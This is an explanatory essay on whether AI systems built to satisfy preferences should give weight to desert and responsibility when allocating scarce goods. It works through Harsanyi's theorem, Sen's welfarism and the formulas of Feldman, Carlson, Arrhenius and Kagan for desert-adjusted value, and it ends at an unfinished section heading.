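# Desert and personal responsibility in AI systems built to satisfy preferences

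## What a preference-satisfaction objective counts and what it leaves out

Desert, in moral philosophy, is what a person ought to receive because of something about that person, such as effort, a contribution or a wrong. Many people think that desert, or the related idea of personal responsibility, bears on who should get a scarce job, loan or hospital bed. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human aims, often starts from a different idea, that a well-designed system gives people what they prefer. Both ideas apply whenever an AI system acts as an allocator, deciding who receives something that not everyone can have. An objective built only from preferences counts how much each person would gain. It leaves out what each person did beforehand, except where that changes the gains or somebody has a preference about it.

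Philosophers disagree about whether leaving out desert and responsibility is a fault. Some think an outcome is better when people get what they deserve. Others think only that nobody should be worse off because of bad luck. A third group would leave out both considerations, or count them only to the extent that people want them counted.

### The objective

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, state the objective as two theses, both of which they criticise. Under the preference-matching thesis, a system that acts for one person, its "principal", should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Under the preference-aggregation thesis, a system that acts for several people should maximise the satisfaction of their preferences taken together. Preference satisfaction here means the degree to which the world is as a person wants it to be,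 not a feeling, so a preference can be satisfied without the person ever finding out.

Aggregation needs a rule for combining preferences, and the usual rule is addition. Its main support in the technical literature is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, so that every outcome x gets a number Uᵢ(x), higher for outcomes that person *i* prefers. Suppose the AI system's own preferences meet the same consistency conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system does too. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum:

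U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights are fixed numbers that do not vary with x. Harsanyi argued separately for making them equal, on the grounds that someone who had to choose without knowing which person they would turn out to be, and who was neutral about risk, would assign the same probability to being each one. The theorem itself allows a designer to give a smaller weight to a person who has behaved badly. Equal weighting excludes past conduct, but it rests on a further moral argument.

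Sums of this kind are still the standard starting point. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, appeal to the same theorem when they restrict their analysis to weighted sums. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values and 87% use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only 9% base values on principles instead. They built the sample by following citations from four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in the title, so the figures are a reasonable guide to the field's most cited technical work but may overstate how far the whole field relies on preferences.

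The philosophical dispute is about the pure objective, however, and trained models only roughly approach it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of the model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the sort of answer people chose. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the goal of such methods as maximising expected preference satisfaction. But annotators mostly answer narrow questions, such as which reply is less harmful, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators are then judging replies against a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Wojtowicz and colleagues show mathematically that, under their assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same expected effect on welfare as a procedure that picks an annotator at random for each query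 and follows that annotator's choice, which can fall well short of the maximum total welfare.

### Why designers are drawn to it

A preference-satisfaction objective is attractive partly because it assumes little about morality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences, about which it starts out uncertain. In a passage from his 2019 book, reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that he talks of preferences rather than values because the former "seems to steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality". A designer who doubts that objective values exist, or that anyone has found them, can hardly program them in. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) concludes that if there are no moral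 facts, as moral anti-realists hold, a system has to learn human values and resolve conflicts among them without any assumptions grounded in such facts.

Designers also have a practical reason to use preferences. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a designer can't simply tell a machine to compute what is "right" and has to give it a question it can compute. People's choices at least give evidence about what they want.

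Russell also thinks that adding up utilities deals with moral disagreement. In the exchange with Gardels, Russell imagines an AI system that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. Its choices will reflect communitarian values when they affect only people who hold those values, and individualist values when they affect only individualists. By the same reasoning, the system would reward hard work among people who want it rewarded and ignore it among people who do not care.

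This modesty is limited, because equal weighting is a moral position, and so is the decision to count every preference. In the same exchange, Russell allows that a person's right to life trumps someone else's religious belief that requires killing that person, "every time". That limits how much weight such a belief can have, and the limit doesn't come from adding up preferences. Once a designer has added one outside consideration, a defender of desert can fairly ask why past conduct can't be added too. Doubt about objective values doesn't favour preferences either, because someone who doubts that desert is objectively real has much the same grounds for doubting that satisfying preferences is objectively good.

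### Welfarism as a limit on information

A preference-satisfaction objective is a form of welfarism, the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off people are in it. The term was already used in economics before Amartya Sen, as *Revisiting the history of welfare economics* (Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa, 2020) recounts, but its present meaning comes from him. Sen, an economist, treated welfarism as a restriction on the information used to judge outcomes. In *On Weights and Measures* (1977), he describes principles of evaluation as ways of making some types of information "inadmissible". A welfarist must rank outcomes using only information about how well off each person is in each one.

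An objective can judge outcomes by people's welfare alone without adding that welfare up. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) presents utilitarianism, which does add it up, as one special case of welfarism. Another is a rule that judges an outcome by the welfare of its worst-off person. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) describes how information is lost at each stage. Welfarism reduces everything about a society of n people to a list of n numbers, and addition then reduces the list to a single total that doesn't record who has what. Sen and Williams compare people in this calculation to petrol tanks in an analysis of national petroleum consumption.

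A preference-satisfaction objective starts from a list that already omits what people did in the past, so replacing the sum with a fairer formula does not restore that information. Wojtowicz and colleagues unintentionally show this. They study systems that maximise total welfare while keeping everyone above a set floor, and they prove that the solution is again a weighted sum, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In data from 2,387 annotators of language-model answers, maximising without floors left some people worse off than random choice would have. Adding floors limited or removed those losses but lowered the average. The extra weight depends on how low a person would fall, regardless of whether misfortune or recklessness was the cause.

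Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, identify the assumptions that do the excluding. They write non-welfare facts into their model explicitly, a person's propensity to work hard among them, and prove that three conditions are enough to make those facts irrelevant:

- The method of ranking works for every possible combination of welfare and non-welfare facts.
- How it ranks two outcomes depends only on facts about those two.
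- If each person is exactly as well off in one outcome as in another, the two are equally good. This is Pareto indifference.

The proof works by substitution, starting with two outcomes, x and y. A third outcome, z, matches x in everyone's welfare but differs in who worked hard, and a fourth, w, matches y in the same way. By Pareto indifference, x is as good as z and y is as good as w, so x must compare with y exactly as z compares with w. Since only facts about a pair can affect how that pair ranks, the same steps can then be used to assign the new facts about hard work to x and y without changing their ranking.

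A believer in desert will reject Pareto indifference, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if each person has the same welfare in both. On the believer's view, one of those outcomes can be better because people in it earned what they have. Blackorby and colleagues reply that preferring an outcome that is better for nobody risks recommending empty gestures.

Welfare and preference satisfaction are not quite the same. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of users who prefer flattery to truth, and Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), doubts the economists' assumption that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. The AI objective still has the form of welfarism, since its only input is one number per person for each outcome. But people also have preferences about matters beyond their own lives, and these preferences are important for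 desert.

### Desert, entitlement and responsibility

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desert* gives the form of a desert claim as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is the deserver, M is the treatment or thing deserved, and B is the desert base, the fact about S that makes the claim true. For example, a student deserves a high grade in virtue of excellent work.

People who agree that somebody deserves something may still disagree about the desert base, the reason the person deserves it. The same entry describes two puzzle makers. One receives a puzzle that is already 80% complete and finishes it, while the other starts from nothing and completes 80%. The first deserves more if the base is finishing the puzzle, but if it is the amount of work, the second deserves more, having done four times as much. An AI system meant to reward desert would first need an answer to questions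 like this.

Some facts about a person cannot be a basis for desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desert* gives the example of an innocent person whose punishment would have good consequences. That is a fact about the person, but it would be very odd to say that the person deserves punishment because of it. Most theorists also hold that desert depends only on what someone has already done or been, though a few allow that a person can deserve something because of what they will do later.

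Desert differs from entitlement, which is a claim created by a law, contract or institutional rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a grandfather who leaves a fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and caring one. The vicious grandchild is entitled to the money but does not deserve it. In another of its examples, an athlete trains for years at great sacrifice, and the organisers cancel the competition at the last minute. She has no entitlement to compete because no rule promised her a contest, but one may well think she deserved the chance. An AI system that correctly applies a bank's or a hospital's rules will give people what those rules entitle them to, which may not be what they deserve. A pure preference objective gives no weight to entitlement or desert in itself. A signed contract affects the total only through what people want and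 what would follow from breaking it.

Responsibility and desert are closely related but not the same. Some philosophers hold that a person can deserve something only on the basis of a fact for which that person is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Fred Feldman, in which diners fall ill because a negligent restaurant served them spoiled food. They deserve compensation because of the harm they suffered, yet they bear no responsibility for that harm. Defenders of the link can reply that somebody is responsible in such cases, namely the restaurant, or that justice requires compensation but "desert" is the wrong word for it. Conversely, someone who takes a sensible risk and loses is partly responsible for the loss but may have done nothing to deserve it.

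### Two patients and one treatment

For example, suppose Ann and Bill have the same illness, equally badly, and their hospital has only one course of treatment. It would raise the welfare of either by 10 units, and whoever goes without gains nothing. Ann fell ill by chance, whereas Bill did something he knew could cause the illness. We assume for now that nobody has any preference about the case except to be well.

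Treating Ann gives her a gain of 10 and Bill nothing, while treating Bill does the reverse. The total is 10 either way, so an AI system that maximises the sum has no reason to choose one patient over the other. Tossing a coin is just as good by this measure, because each patient's expected gain is 5 and the total is still 10.

If Bill's gain is instead 10.1, treating him yields (0, 10.1), and a system that maximises the sum must treat him, however reckless he was. It cannot even toss a coin, because giving Ann any chance p > 0 of getting the treatment lowers the expected total from 10.1 to 10.1 − 0.1p.

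Ann does no better under a different welfarist formula. Sen discusses a rule called leximin, which compares outcomes by their worst-off person and, if those tie, by the next worst-off, and so on. If Ann and Bill start at the same level, the untreated patient ends up equally badly off whoever is treated. Leximin then compares the treated patients and favors treating Bill, because his 10.1 is higher than Ann's 10.

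One could object on Ann's behalf that she deserves the treatment more. One could also say, without accusing Bill of anything, that he should bear the cost of a risk he chose to run, which is closer to the views that separate chosen from unchosen bad luck. On either reading, a designer could use Bill's history to break the tie at 10 against 10 without losing any welfare. I doubt

 that this would satisfy many people who care about responsibility, since a difference of 0.1 units, or 0.001, would override it. To hold that history matters in itself is to accept some loss of total welfare for its sake, and then one has to say how much. Someone who thinks that medicine should ignore blame can read the same example as a point in favour of the objective.

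### How history can still enter

Bill's past can change the decision even when only preference satisfaction counts, for example by lowering his expected benefit. Suppose his habits create a one-in-five chance that the illness returns at once and wipes out his gain of 10.1. His expected gain is then 0.8 × 10.1, or 8.08, so Ann gets the treatment. Bill's conduct counts against him only as evidence of how much he would benefit. An inherited condition that carried the same risk would lower his expected gain by the same amount. If he had given up the habits and the danger had passed, his old recklessness would not affect the decision.

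Effects on other people count in a similar way. If a known policy of treating cautious patients first led enough people to avoid the risk, preventing their illness could easily be worth more than 0.1 units. These reasons are forward-looking because they concern what an allocation will bring about, whereas desert, on most accounts, gives backward-looking reasons, which concern what a person did. The good effects of such a policy would not show that Bill deserves to wait, just as the good effects of punishing an innocent person would not show that the person deserves punishment.

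The other way a patient's history can affect the score is through somebody's preferences about that history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate welfare preferences, which concern only how one's own life goes, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social views. Onlookers' opinions of Bill therefore count only if the system includes all-things-considered preferences. Suppose it does, and twenty other people each have a preference, worth 0.01 units, that the patient who took no risk should go first. Treating Ann then scores 10 + 0.2 = 10.2 against Bill's 10.1, so Ann gets the treatment. This result depends on the number and strength of the preferences, not on whether they are sound. If the same twenty people admired Bill's daring and wanted him treated for it, their 0.2 units would count toward treating him instead.

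Much therefore depends on what designers ask people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say yes when asked whether they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories. That answer may reflect the users' immediate welfare well but their overall judgement poorly, since the latter would also depend on the claims of the copyright holders. Similarly, a hospital that asked patients only how much they wanted to be well would not learn their views about risk and blame.

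Even if a system asks people the right question, it can learn only the preferences they have. If Ann has no opinion about Bill's past and nobody else hears of the case, no other preference adds to her 10 units, and Bill gets the treatment. Sen and Williams hold that giving a person a fair deal may be important even when that person does not specifically desire it.

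## Views on which welfare counts for more when it is deserved

Utilitarianism, like a pure preference objective, gives no weight to Bill's past in itself. Vallentyne (1995), in *Taking Justice Too Seriously*, points out that utilitarians can take account of people's beliefs about justice, but not of justice itself. Such beliefs matter to them because people may riot over a supposed injustice. One remedy is to include desert in the measure of how good an outcome is, so that a gain counts for more when its recipient deserves it, whether or not anyone wants it to.

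### Feldman's theory

The philosopher Fred Feldman developed a much-discussed theory of this kind in the 1990s. He was defending consequentialism, the view that the right act is whichever one has the best outcome, against the complaint that it ignores justice. Feldman (1997) illustrates the complaint with an example in *Adjusting utility for justice*. The Haves have always lived well on goods they stole from the Have Nots, to whom they are cruel. The Have Nots have suffered all their lives and still treat everyone with respect. Someone can now give extra goods to one group or the other, and the resulting pleasure will be the same either way, so adding up pleasure gives no reason to favour the Have Nots.

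John Rawls made the broader complaint that utilitarians care about the sum of welfare and not about who gets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how an appeal to desert could answer him. Suppose Smith and Jones each deserve 25 units of welfare. Giving each 25 produces the same total as giving Smith 50 and Jones nothing, but a desert-adjusted theory can rank the equal outcome higher because both get what they deserve.

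Feldman's reply remains consequentialist. He changes which outcomes count as good, but the right act is still the one that produces the most good. He adds no separate rule of fairness that limits what people may do to bring about good outcomes. A consequentialist can therefore agree with someone who protests that the Have Nots have been treated unfairly, because on Feldman's view that unfairness makes the outcome worse.

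In *Desert as Fit*, Arrhenius lists the six principles Feldman uses to describe how desert adjusts the value of welfare. They cover pleasure and pain for people who deserve some pleasure (positive desert), some pain (negative desert) or neither (neutral desert).

| Recipient's desert | Effect on the goodness of pleasure | Effect on the badness of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Increases it | Increases it |
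| Negative | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Neutral | None | None |

On Feldman's view, a headache is a worse thing when a kind person has it than when a cruel person does. Feldman uses pleasure and pain mainly because they make the view easier to explain, and he could have used another account of welfare, including one based on preferences.

His desert bases include having had too much or too little pleasure or pain in the past, moral worthiness, rights and legitimate claims, and past conscientious efforts. The Have Nots are deserving on nearly all of these. Some of the bases, such as past suffering, are outside a person's control, so doubts about free will would threaten only part of the list. It is harder to turn the list into an amount. Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, knows of nobody who has shown how to convert a ranking of how deserving people are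 into a figure for how much welfare each deserves. The examples that follow assume such figures.

### Multiplying by desert, or measuring the gap

Feldman's principles give the direction of desert's effect on value but not its size. The simplest way to set the size, called the multiplier version, is to multiply each person's welfare by the welfare that person deserves, then add up the results. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith deserves 10 units and Jones deserves 20, and somebody can provide 10 units to one of them. The outcome is worth 10 × 10 = 100 if Smith gets the units and 10 × 20 = 200 if Jones does, so the same benefit improves the world more when it goes to Jones. This is a weighted sum like the one in Harsanyi's theorem, with desert as the weights.

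Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, starts from a case much like that of Ann and Bill. A factory explosion has injured Amos and Boris, who are in equal pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If Boris negligently caused the explosion, Kagan thinks most people would give the dose to Amos. One way to capture this is to discount benefits to people who are at fault, say by 20% for someone slightly culpable. That discount would cut Bill's gain from 10.1 units to 8.08, so Ann would get the treatment. Bill would need a gain of more than 12.5 units to get it instead. A discount for fault, unlike a deduction for the risk of relapse, can still apply when Bill's prospects are as good as anyone's.

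Multiplying welfare by desert gives the wrong answer when someone already has more than they deserve. Suppose Jones deserves 20 units of welfare and already has 100, while Smith deserves 10 and has none, and 10 more units can go to either of them. The multiplier version favours Jones, because each unit he gets counts twenty times, however many he already has. But giving the units to Smith would bring him to exactly what he deserves.

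The fit version uses the gap between what people have and what they deserve. Each person contributes

welfare − |welfare − desert|

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The two versions score the options as follows.

| Option | Multiplier version | Fit version |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing: Smith 0, Jones 100 | (0 × 10) + (100 × 20) = 2,000 | (0 − 10) + (100 − 80) = 10 |
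| Add 10 for Smith: Smith 10, Jones 100 | (10 × 10) + (100 × 20) = 2,100 | (10 − 0) + (100 − 80) = 30 |
| Add 10 for Jones: Smith 0, Jones 110 | (0 × 10) + (110 × 20) = 2,200 | (0 − 10) + (110 − 90) = 10 |

The fit version favours Smith. If w is a person's welfare and d is the welfare that person deserves, the formula simplifies to 2w − d below the deserved level, so each extra unit of welfare adds 2 to the value of the outcome. Above that level it simplifies to d, so extra units add nothing. The new goods should therefore go to the Have Nots, provided that the Haves already have more than they deserve.

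The drawback of this theory is that welfare above the deserved level adds no value to the outcome. If Jones lost 80 of his 100 units and nobody gained them, the total value would stay the same. Such a theory can conflict with the Pareto principle, which ranks an outcome higher whenever everyone is better off in it. The multiplier version avoids that conflict as long as every multiplier is positive.

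### The inconsistency in Feldman's figures

It is unclear which version Feldman held. Persson (1997), in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, finds three possible readings. The value of pleasure might depend on how much the recipient deserves (the "Merit-idea"), on how closely what they receive matches what they deserve (the "Fit-idea"), or on some combination of the two.

Two of the values Feldman assigns to lives conflict with the principle that positive desert makes pleasure better. He gives a value of 2 to the life of someone who deserves one unit of pleasure and receives it, but −49 to the life of someone who deserves 100 units and receives only one. Both people receive one unit, so the principle implies that the more deserving person's unit should have the higher value. As Arrhenius points out, −49 makes sense only if a poor fit between what someone deserves and what they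 receive can make their life reduce the value of the world.

Feldman hoped that desert could also block what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. On his view, if everyone deserves 100 units of welfare, a life with one unit is worth −49, and adding more such lives makes the outcome worse. But if the people in the huge population deserve only one unit each, each of their lives is worth 2 and the conclusion follows again. Whether desert blocks the conclusion therefore depends on how much people deserve simply for existing, which is difficult to establish.

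The six principles and Feldman's treatment of distribution mostly fit the Merit-idea, but his argument about populations depends on the Fit-idea. One could try to combine the two ideas by holding that positive desert makes pleasure better only when people receive roughly what they deserve. This would remove the contradiction, but only by restricting the principle that caused it. Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, suggests that Feldman actually held this combined view.

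### Equal shares for the equally deserving

Carlson makes two demands of any theory meant to answer the complaint about justice:

- If there is exactly enough welfare for everyone to have what they deserve, that distribution should be better than any other.
- If everyone is equally deserving, an equal division of a fixed amount should be better than any unequal one.

Feldman's theory should rank an equal split between two equally deserving people above giving everything to one of them, but his figures do not. For a person who deserves 100 units, he puts the value of receiving 100 at 200 and the value of receiving nothing at −50. If two such people have 100 units to share, giving everything to one of them is worth 200 − 50 = 150. Carlson reads Feldman's graph as putting the value of receiving 50 units at about 60, so an equal split is worth only about 120. Vallentyne reads the same point as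 75, which makes the two divisions equally good. Feldman's figure of −49 for a single unit supports Carlson's reading, because it means that the first unit adds only 1, whereas on a straight line from −50 to 200 it would add 2.5.

Redrawing the graph would not be enough, because Feldman's principles about neutral desert also cause a problem. If two people deserve neither pleasure nor pain, these principles count their pleasures and pains at face value. When one gets 10 units of pleasure and the other gets 10 of pain, the total is therefore zero, the same as when both get nothing. Yet in the second outcome both get exactly what they deserve and fare equally well. Vallentyne proposed that a person's desert for each further unit should shrink as that person gets more, so that someone who deserves 5 units has a stronger claim to the first than to the fifth. This would favour sharing between people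 with positive desert. But Vallentyne accepted Feldman's principles about neutral desert, so, as Carlson notes, the conflict remains.

Carlson's own formula makes shortfalls count more steeply as they grow, and makes excess count less and less:

value = d + (w − d)ᵏ if w is at least d, where k is between 0 and 1

value = d − (d − w)ᵐ if w is less than d, where m is greater than 1

This works only for whole units, as Carlson says, and even then there are exceptions when someone is exactly one unit from what they deserve, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Fractions cause a worse problem. Suppose two people deserve 10 units each and there are 20 to share. With k = ½ and m = 2, giving each person 10 scores 20, but giving one person 10.5 and the other 9.5 scores about 20.46.

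Persson thinks that no value of m gives sensible results. If m is close to 1, giving one of two people 10 units and the other nothing is about as good as giving each of them 4.5, so equality hardly matters. Setting m at 2 gives equality more weight, but then even quite good lives lower the value of the world. Someone who deserves 10 units and gets 6 contributes 10 − 4² = −6, because the shortfall of 4 is squared.

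Arrhenius's repair separates two things that Feldman ran together. The value of a life is the person's welfare plus a separate amount for how well that welfare fits what the person deserves:

value = w + F(w, d)

Feldman's figure of 2 then splits into 1 for the pleasure and 1 for the fit, and his −49 into 1 for the pleasure and −50 for the misfit. Arrhenius sets only three conditions on F rather than giving a complete formula. Among people with the same desert, a smaller gap is better, and gaps of the same size in either direction are equally bad. Closing part of a gap also matters more the wider the gap is.

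These conditions are enough to favour equality among equally deserving people. Suppose two people deserve 10 units each, one has 3 and the other has none, and there are 3 more units to give. Total welfare will be 6 whoever gets them, so the possible outcomes differ only in fit. Giving the units to the person with none improves fit more, because that person is further from 10. The same argument works for larger groups, one pair at a time. If four equally deserving people have 10, 8, 6 and 4 units, evening out pairs leads first to 9, 9, 5 and 5 and then to 7 each, and the outcome improves at each step.

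The formulas compare as follows on Carlson's two demands.

| Formula | Exact desert is best when there is exactly enough | Equal division is best among equals |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | No: it gives everything to the most deserving | No: every division scores the same |
| Simple fit | Yes | No: many unequal divisions tie with the equal one |
| Feldman's values | No | No |
| Carlson's formula | For whole units, with exceptions | For whole units, with exceptions |
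| Arrhenius's repair | Yes | Yes |

When people are equally deserving, the result looks much like the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Rendall argues that the priority view, properly understood, is desert-adjusted utilitarianism on the assumption that nobody has any other claims.

Separating fit from welfare may also better explain how people ought to feel about punishment. The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects that if deserved pain is simply good, the right response to it is pleasure alone. He thinks people should feel satisfaction that justice is being done, mixed with distress at the suffering. Arrhenius does not find this objection decisive against Feldman, who can reply that the pain is still bad for the person in pain, which is reason enough for distress.

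Arrhenius himself raises a more troubling objection, which is that some fit theories imply that we could improve the world by making people less virtuous. Suppose someone has 10 units of welfare but deserves 20. On the simple fit formula, that life adds nothing to the value of the world. If the person stops making conscientious efforts and comes to deserve only 10, it adds 10, although nobody is any happier. Carlson's formula has the same implication. Arrhenius avoids it by comparing fit only between people who deserve the same amount. His theory therefore doesn't settle whether the world gets better when someone's virtue declines, and most people would want a theory of desert to rule this out.

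Rough ideas about desert also leave open how to divide scarce goods. If two people deserve 8 and 4 units and there are only 6 to share, a rule that equalises shortfalls gives them 5 and 1. A rule of proportion gives them 4 and 2, which is half of what each deserves. Proportion may seem fairer here, but the ratio is undefined when someone deserves zero. The rule also requires precise comparisons, such as that one person deserves exactly twice as much as another. Skow (2011), in *How to adjust utility for desert*, calls the general problem an "embarrassment of riches", since too many formulas fit the same rough ideas about desert. He defends one of them, but an allocator would have to choose a formula before using any theory of this kind, and different choices favour different people.

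### Kagan's desert graphs

Kagan draws a graph for each person. The horizontal axis is the person's welfare, and the vertical axis is how good it is, as far as desert goes, that the person is at that level. On the multiplier version, every graph is a straight line, steeper for more deserving people. Retributivists believe that some people are vicious enough to deserve suffering, which on this version requires a negative multiplier. The line for such people slopes downward, so the more they suffer, the better, without limit. Kagan rejects the multiplier version partly for this reason, since even a retributivist should think that at some point they have suffered enough.

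Kagan therefore replaces the line with a mountain. The peak marks the level of welfare the person deserves, and the value falls on both sides because it is worse to have either less or more than one deserves. More virtuous people have peaks further to the right, though Kagan uses virtue only as a stand-in for whatever the correct desert base turns out to be. Retributivists allow some peaks to the left of zero, where suffering is deserved, while those he calls moderates do not.

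The two slopes differ from person to person. Suppose that either a saint or a sinner must end up 10 units short of what they deserve. Kagan thinks it is better for the sinner to fall short, so the saint's mountain must be steeper on the left. If one of them must instead get 10 units too many, he also thinks it is better for the saint to get them, so the saint's mountain must be gentler on the right. As virtue increases, the mountain therefore swings like a bell, with its left side becoming steeper and its right side gentler.

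Hurka, in his review *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan*, doubts this last step. For a vicious person, Kagan's mountain is gentle on the left and steep on the right, which makes too much punishment less bad than too little. But many people think that over-punishing even a bad person is the greater injustice. Kagan could reply that they are reacting to the suffering itself, which his vertical axis leaves out. Hurka expects that many would still hold their view purely as a matter of justice, and if they would, the reply fails.

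Kagan also prefers mountains with curved sides, which get steeper further from the peak. Like Arrhenius's condition about wide gaps, this means that when two equally deserving people both have less than they deserve, helping the one who is further behind does more good. Hurka, in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic*, also uses curves for individual lives, and they favour distributions in proportion to virtue without giving value to proportion itself. His curves for very virtuous and very vicious people go deeper below zero, because he thinks failing to reward great virtue or punish great vice is a greater evil. An amount of pain that is good when a mildly vicious person suffers it can be bad when a horribly vicious person does, because it is so much less than that person deserves.

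Another question is how high the peaks should be, meaning how good it is when someone gets exactly what they deserve. If all the peaks are the same height, it is equally important for everyone to get what they deserve. Kagan also considers peaks that reach only zero, so that giving people what they deserve removes something bad without adding anything good, and peaks that rise with the amount of happiness or suffering deserved. Hurka finds higher peaks for greater virtue attractive. Given a choice, he would rather Nelson Mandela got what he deserved than a person of only slight virtue did.

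### Comparing people with one another

So far each person's contribution depends only on that person's own welfare and desert. Persson objects that justice involves comparisons between people, which none of the three readings of Feldman takes into account. Arrhenius's repair partly answers the objection, since it favours equal shares among equals while still valuing each life separately. Kagan thinks this still leaves out a further consideration, which he calls comparative desert. Suppose Alfred has more than he deserves and nobody can change that. Bertha is far more virtuous and has exactly what she deserves, but it is less than Alfred has. Going by her own mountain, any increase in her welfare would make things worse. Yet there seems to be some reason to raise her above him.

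On a traditional account, comparative desert depends on ratios, so someone who is twice as virtuous should be twice as well off. Kagan shows that this account gives badly wrong results when one person deserves to suffer. Say a vicious man deserves a welfare level of −10 and a virtuous woman deserves 20. If he is actually at −5, she would have to be at 10 to keep the same ratio, so she would get half of what she deserves because he suffers less than he deserves.

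Kagan proposes that comparative desert is satisfied when people miss their peaks on the graphs in the same direction and by the same vertical distance. If the vicious man has more than he deserves, the virtuous woman should also have more than she deserves. Equally deserving people have identical mountains, so this rule puts them at the same level.

Hurka calls the proposal original, "even brilliantly so", but thinks it can favour the virtuous too much. Suppose one person is five times as virtuous as another and has a peak five times as high. If the less virtuous person can get only half of what she deserves, equal vertical drops leave the more virtuous one with 90% of what he deserves. He is then nine times as happy as she is, though only five times as virtuous. Hurka also thinks the ratio view can be defended against Kagan's case if its defenders apply it only among the virtuous or only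 among the vicious, and make no exact claim about mixed pairs.

Arrhenius doubts that comparative desert is needed. One of Hurka's arguments for it concerns two equally virtuous people who both have less than they deserve, one of them much less. Hurka thinks that lowering the better-off person to the other's level would be better in one respect. Arrhenius replies that it would still be worse overall, because the better-off person loses welfare and moves further from what they deserve. If a supposed value never changes which outcome is better overall, a simpler theory can leave it out.

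To generalize this argument, Arrhenius adds the principle that more welfare always makes a person's life more valuable, even when the person already has too much. Retributivists will reject this principle, but he thinks comparative desert also creates a problem for them. If one vicious criminal has escaped and lives in luxury while another is in prison with a slightly lenient sentence, comparative desert gives a reason to make the prisoner as comfortable as the fugitive, which retributivists would find absurd.

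The principle that more welfare is better for each life is persuasive when one person can gain or lose without affecting anyone else. It is less persuasive when a scarce good must go to one of two people. Either choice gives one person more welfare and the other less, so the principle does not settle who should get the good. How each person is doing compared with the other could still settle it.

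### Desert and rights

Vallentyne has a more basic disagreement with Feldman. He thinks it is more plausible to build justice directly into the account of what people may do, through rights, than into the account of which outcomes are good. The standard test is the transplant case, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Feldman suggests that his theory can handle such cases.

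Under the simple fit formula, at least, killing one person to save five patients still raises the total. Suppose all six people deserve 50 units over their lives, and each will have 50 if they live and 10 if they die now. The killing lowers the victim's contribution from 50 to −30, a loss of 80. It raises each patient's contribution by 80, so the total rises by 400 − 80 = 320. When everybody is equally deserving, adjusting for desert doubles both the loss and the gains, so it doesn't change which option has the higher total.

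Feldman can reply that the healthy person has a right to life, since he counts rights among the desert bases. This reply doesn't help under the simple formula, which counts each unit below the deserved level double however high that level is. Under a curved formula, raising what the victim deserves would make the loss count for more, but a large enough number of patients would still outweigh the loss as long as its weight is finite. *Readjusting Utility for Justice* (Cooley, 2000) concludes that Feldman may escape the exact counterexamples that defeat other utilitarians but remains open to different ones. By contrast, *The Right, the Good and the Problem of Distinct Identities* argues that Feldman's theory gives justice absolute priority over welfare. That would make it a deontological theory, on which some duties hold however much good would come of breaking them.

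Either result is a problem for Feldman, who wanted to answer the complaint about justice in full and remain a consequentialist. The problem matters less in a case like Ann and Bill's. If neither has a right to the one available course of treatment, an allocator can give weight to desert without violating anyone's rights.

### What citizens deserve from their country

The theories described so far treat welfare as the only deserved thing that affects the value of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose neighbour accidentally tore up some of his plants. The man deserves an apology but does not care about getting one, so an apology would not improve his life. These theories therefore imply that it would not improve the world either, even though he deserves it. Their defenders can reply that only moral desert affects how good the world is, and that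 what people morally deserve is a level of welfare.

Feldman later moved to a different kind of theory. In his 2016 book, *Distributive Justice: Getting What We Deserve from Our Country*, he holds that justice in a country's political and economic arrangements consists in citizens getting what they deserve from the country. He contrasts this with "cosmic desert", the view that a society is perfectly just only if all its members receive everything they deserve. That would include every grade a student deserves and every apology and thank-you note one neighbour deserves from another, which is far more than any government could arrange.

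The later theory is therefore narrower about who has to provide what people deserve. A neighbour's failure to apologise no longer counts as an injustice in the country's arrangements. The theory also allows that Bill might deserve less happiness than Ann over his whole life but just as much from a public hospital, a distinction that a single figure for deserved welfare hides.

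## Views on which only unchosen disadvantage calls for redress

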